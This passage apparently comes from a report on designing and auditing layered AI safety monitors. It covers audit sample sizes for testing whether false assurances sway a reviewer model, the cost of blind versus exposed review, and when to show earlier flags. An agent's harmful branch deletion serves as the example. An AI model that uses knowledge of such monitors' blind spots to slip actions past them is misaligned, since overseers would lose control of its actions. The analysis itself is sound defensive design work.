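Measuring blocked corrections requires examples of the fast model's real errors. Wrongly flagged actions are easy to collect, since the fast model produces 990 a day. The harmful actions it misses are much rarer, so the company will have to gather them from incidents and the random sample.

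The number of planted items depends on how often the blind and exposed verdicts differ. For the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift), the approximate formula is:

items needed = 7.85 × d / s²

Here s is the shift to detect and d is the share of items on which the two verdicts differ. Suppose that, when shown a false assurance, the stronger model misses 15% of all harmful items that it caught without the assurance, and catches another 5% that it had missed. Then s is 0.10, d is 0.20, and the audit needs about 160 harmful items.

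| Comparison | Items needed to detect a 10-point shift |
|---|---|
| Same items blind and exposed, verdicts differ on 10% | About 80 |
| Same items blind and exposed, verdicts differ on 20% | About 160 |
| Same items blind and exposed, verdicts differ on 30% | About 240 |
| Different items in each condition, detection falls from 80% to 70% | About 290 in each |

The last row applies to human reviewers who would remember an item if they saw it twice. False alarms need their own set of items because reviewers may respond to them differently. A full audit of one AI reviewer therefore needs about 320 planted items. Running each item four times takes about 1,300 reviews, or an eighth of the stronger model's work for one day. If d stays the same, detecting a 5-point shift takes four times as many items.

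In this design the stronger model never sees the flags, so auditing it mainly provides a baseline and indicates what would happen if flags leaked through. The arbiter and the human do see material from earlier reviewers, so the company should test them with false claims too. It should repeat the audit whenever it changes a model or a prompt.

### What independence costs, and when to show the marks

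Blind review of every action makes the stronger model's workload more than nine times as large, because it reviews the 8,930 actions the fast model doesn't flag as well as the 1,070 it does. If either model can stop an action, the extra reviews stop 16 more harmful actions when the models' errors are independent, or about 560 reviews for each. If the same actions are hard for both models, the extra reviews stop only seven more, or nearly 1,300 reviews for each. Reviewing a random tenth of the unflagged actions would take far fewer reviews and help measure how often the fast model misses harmful actions, but it would stop only one or two of the 20 that went unflagged.

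Reviewing finished work can cost much less than reviewing each action. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding a critic and the repairs that followed raised total costs by 13 to 25% on one set of coding tasks and by at most 4% on the other. The share of tasks solved rose by 4 to 10 percentage points. But a review at the end can't prevent the damage from an action like the branch deletion, which is immediate.

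The case for showing marks is strongest when the first stage is much better than the second. Suppose the first reviewer is right 95% of the time and the second 70%, with independent errors. If the second reviewer works blind and decides alone, the better opinion goes unused and accuracy is 70%. If the company instead sends disagreements to an arbiter, the arbiter receives 32% of all items, and the first reviewer is right on about 89% of them.

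A second reviewer that sees the marks and defers sensibly could reach 95%, but so could the first reviewer alone. Showing the second reviewer the marks is worthwhile only if it sometimes has strong evidence that the first one lacks, and can recognize when it does. For example, a weaker model with access to the user's earlier messages might have evidence that the user had approved the branch deletion.

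Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy they found lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. But showing people the predictions on uncertain cases added almost nothing to the benefit of letting the AI decide the others. People gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

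A first stage that is better overall may still be worse on the items that matter. The AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind did better than people on the full set of sentences but worse on those where its confidence was low. The company should compare blind and exposed accuracy separately for each kind of action, using marks that are right as often as the fast model's real ones. If all the planted marks were false, the comparison would always favour blind review.
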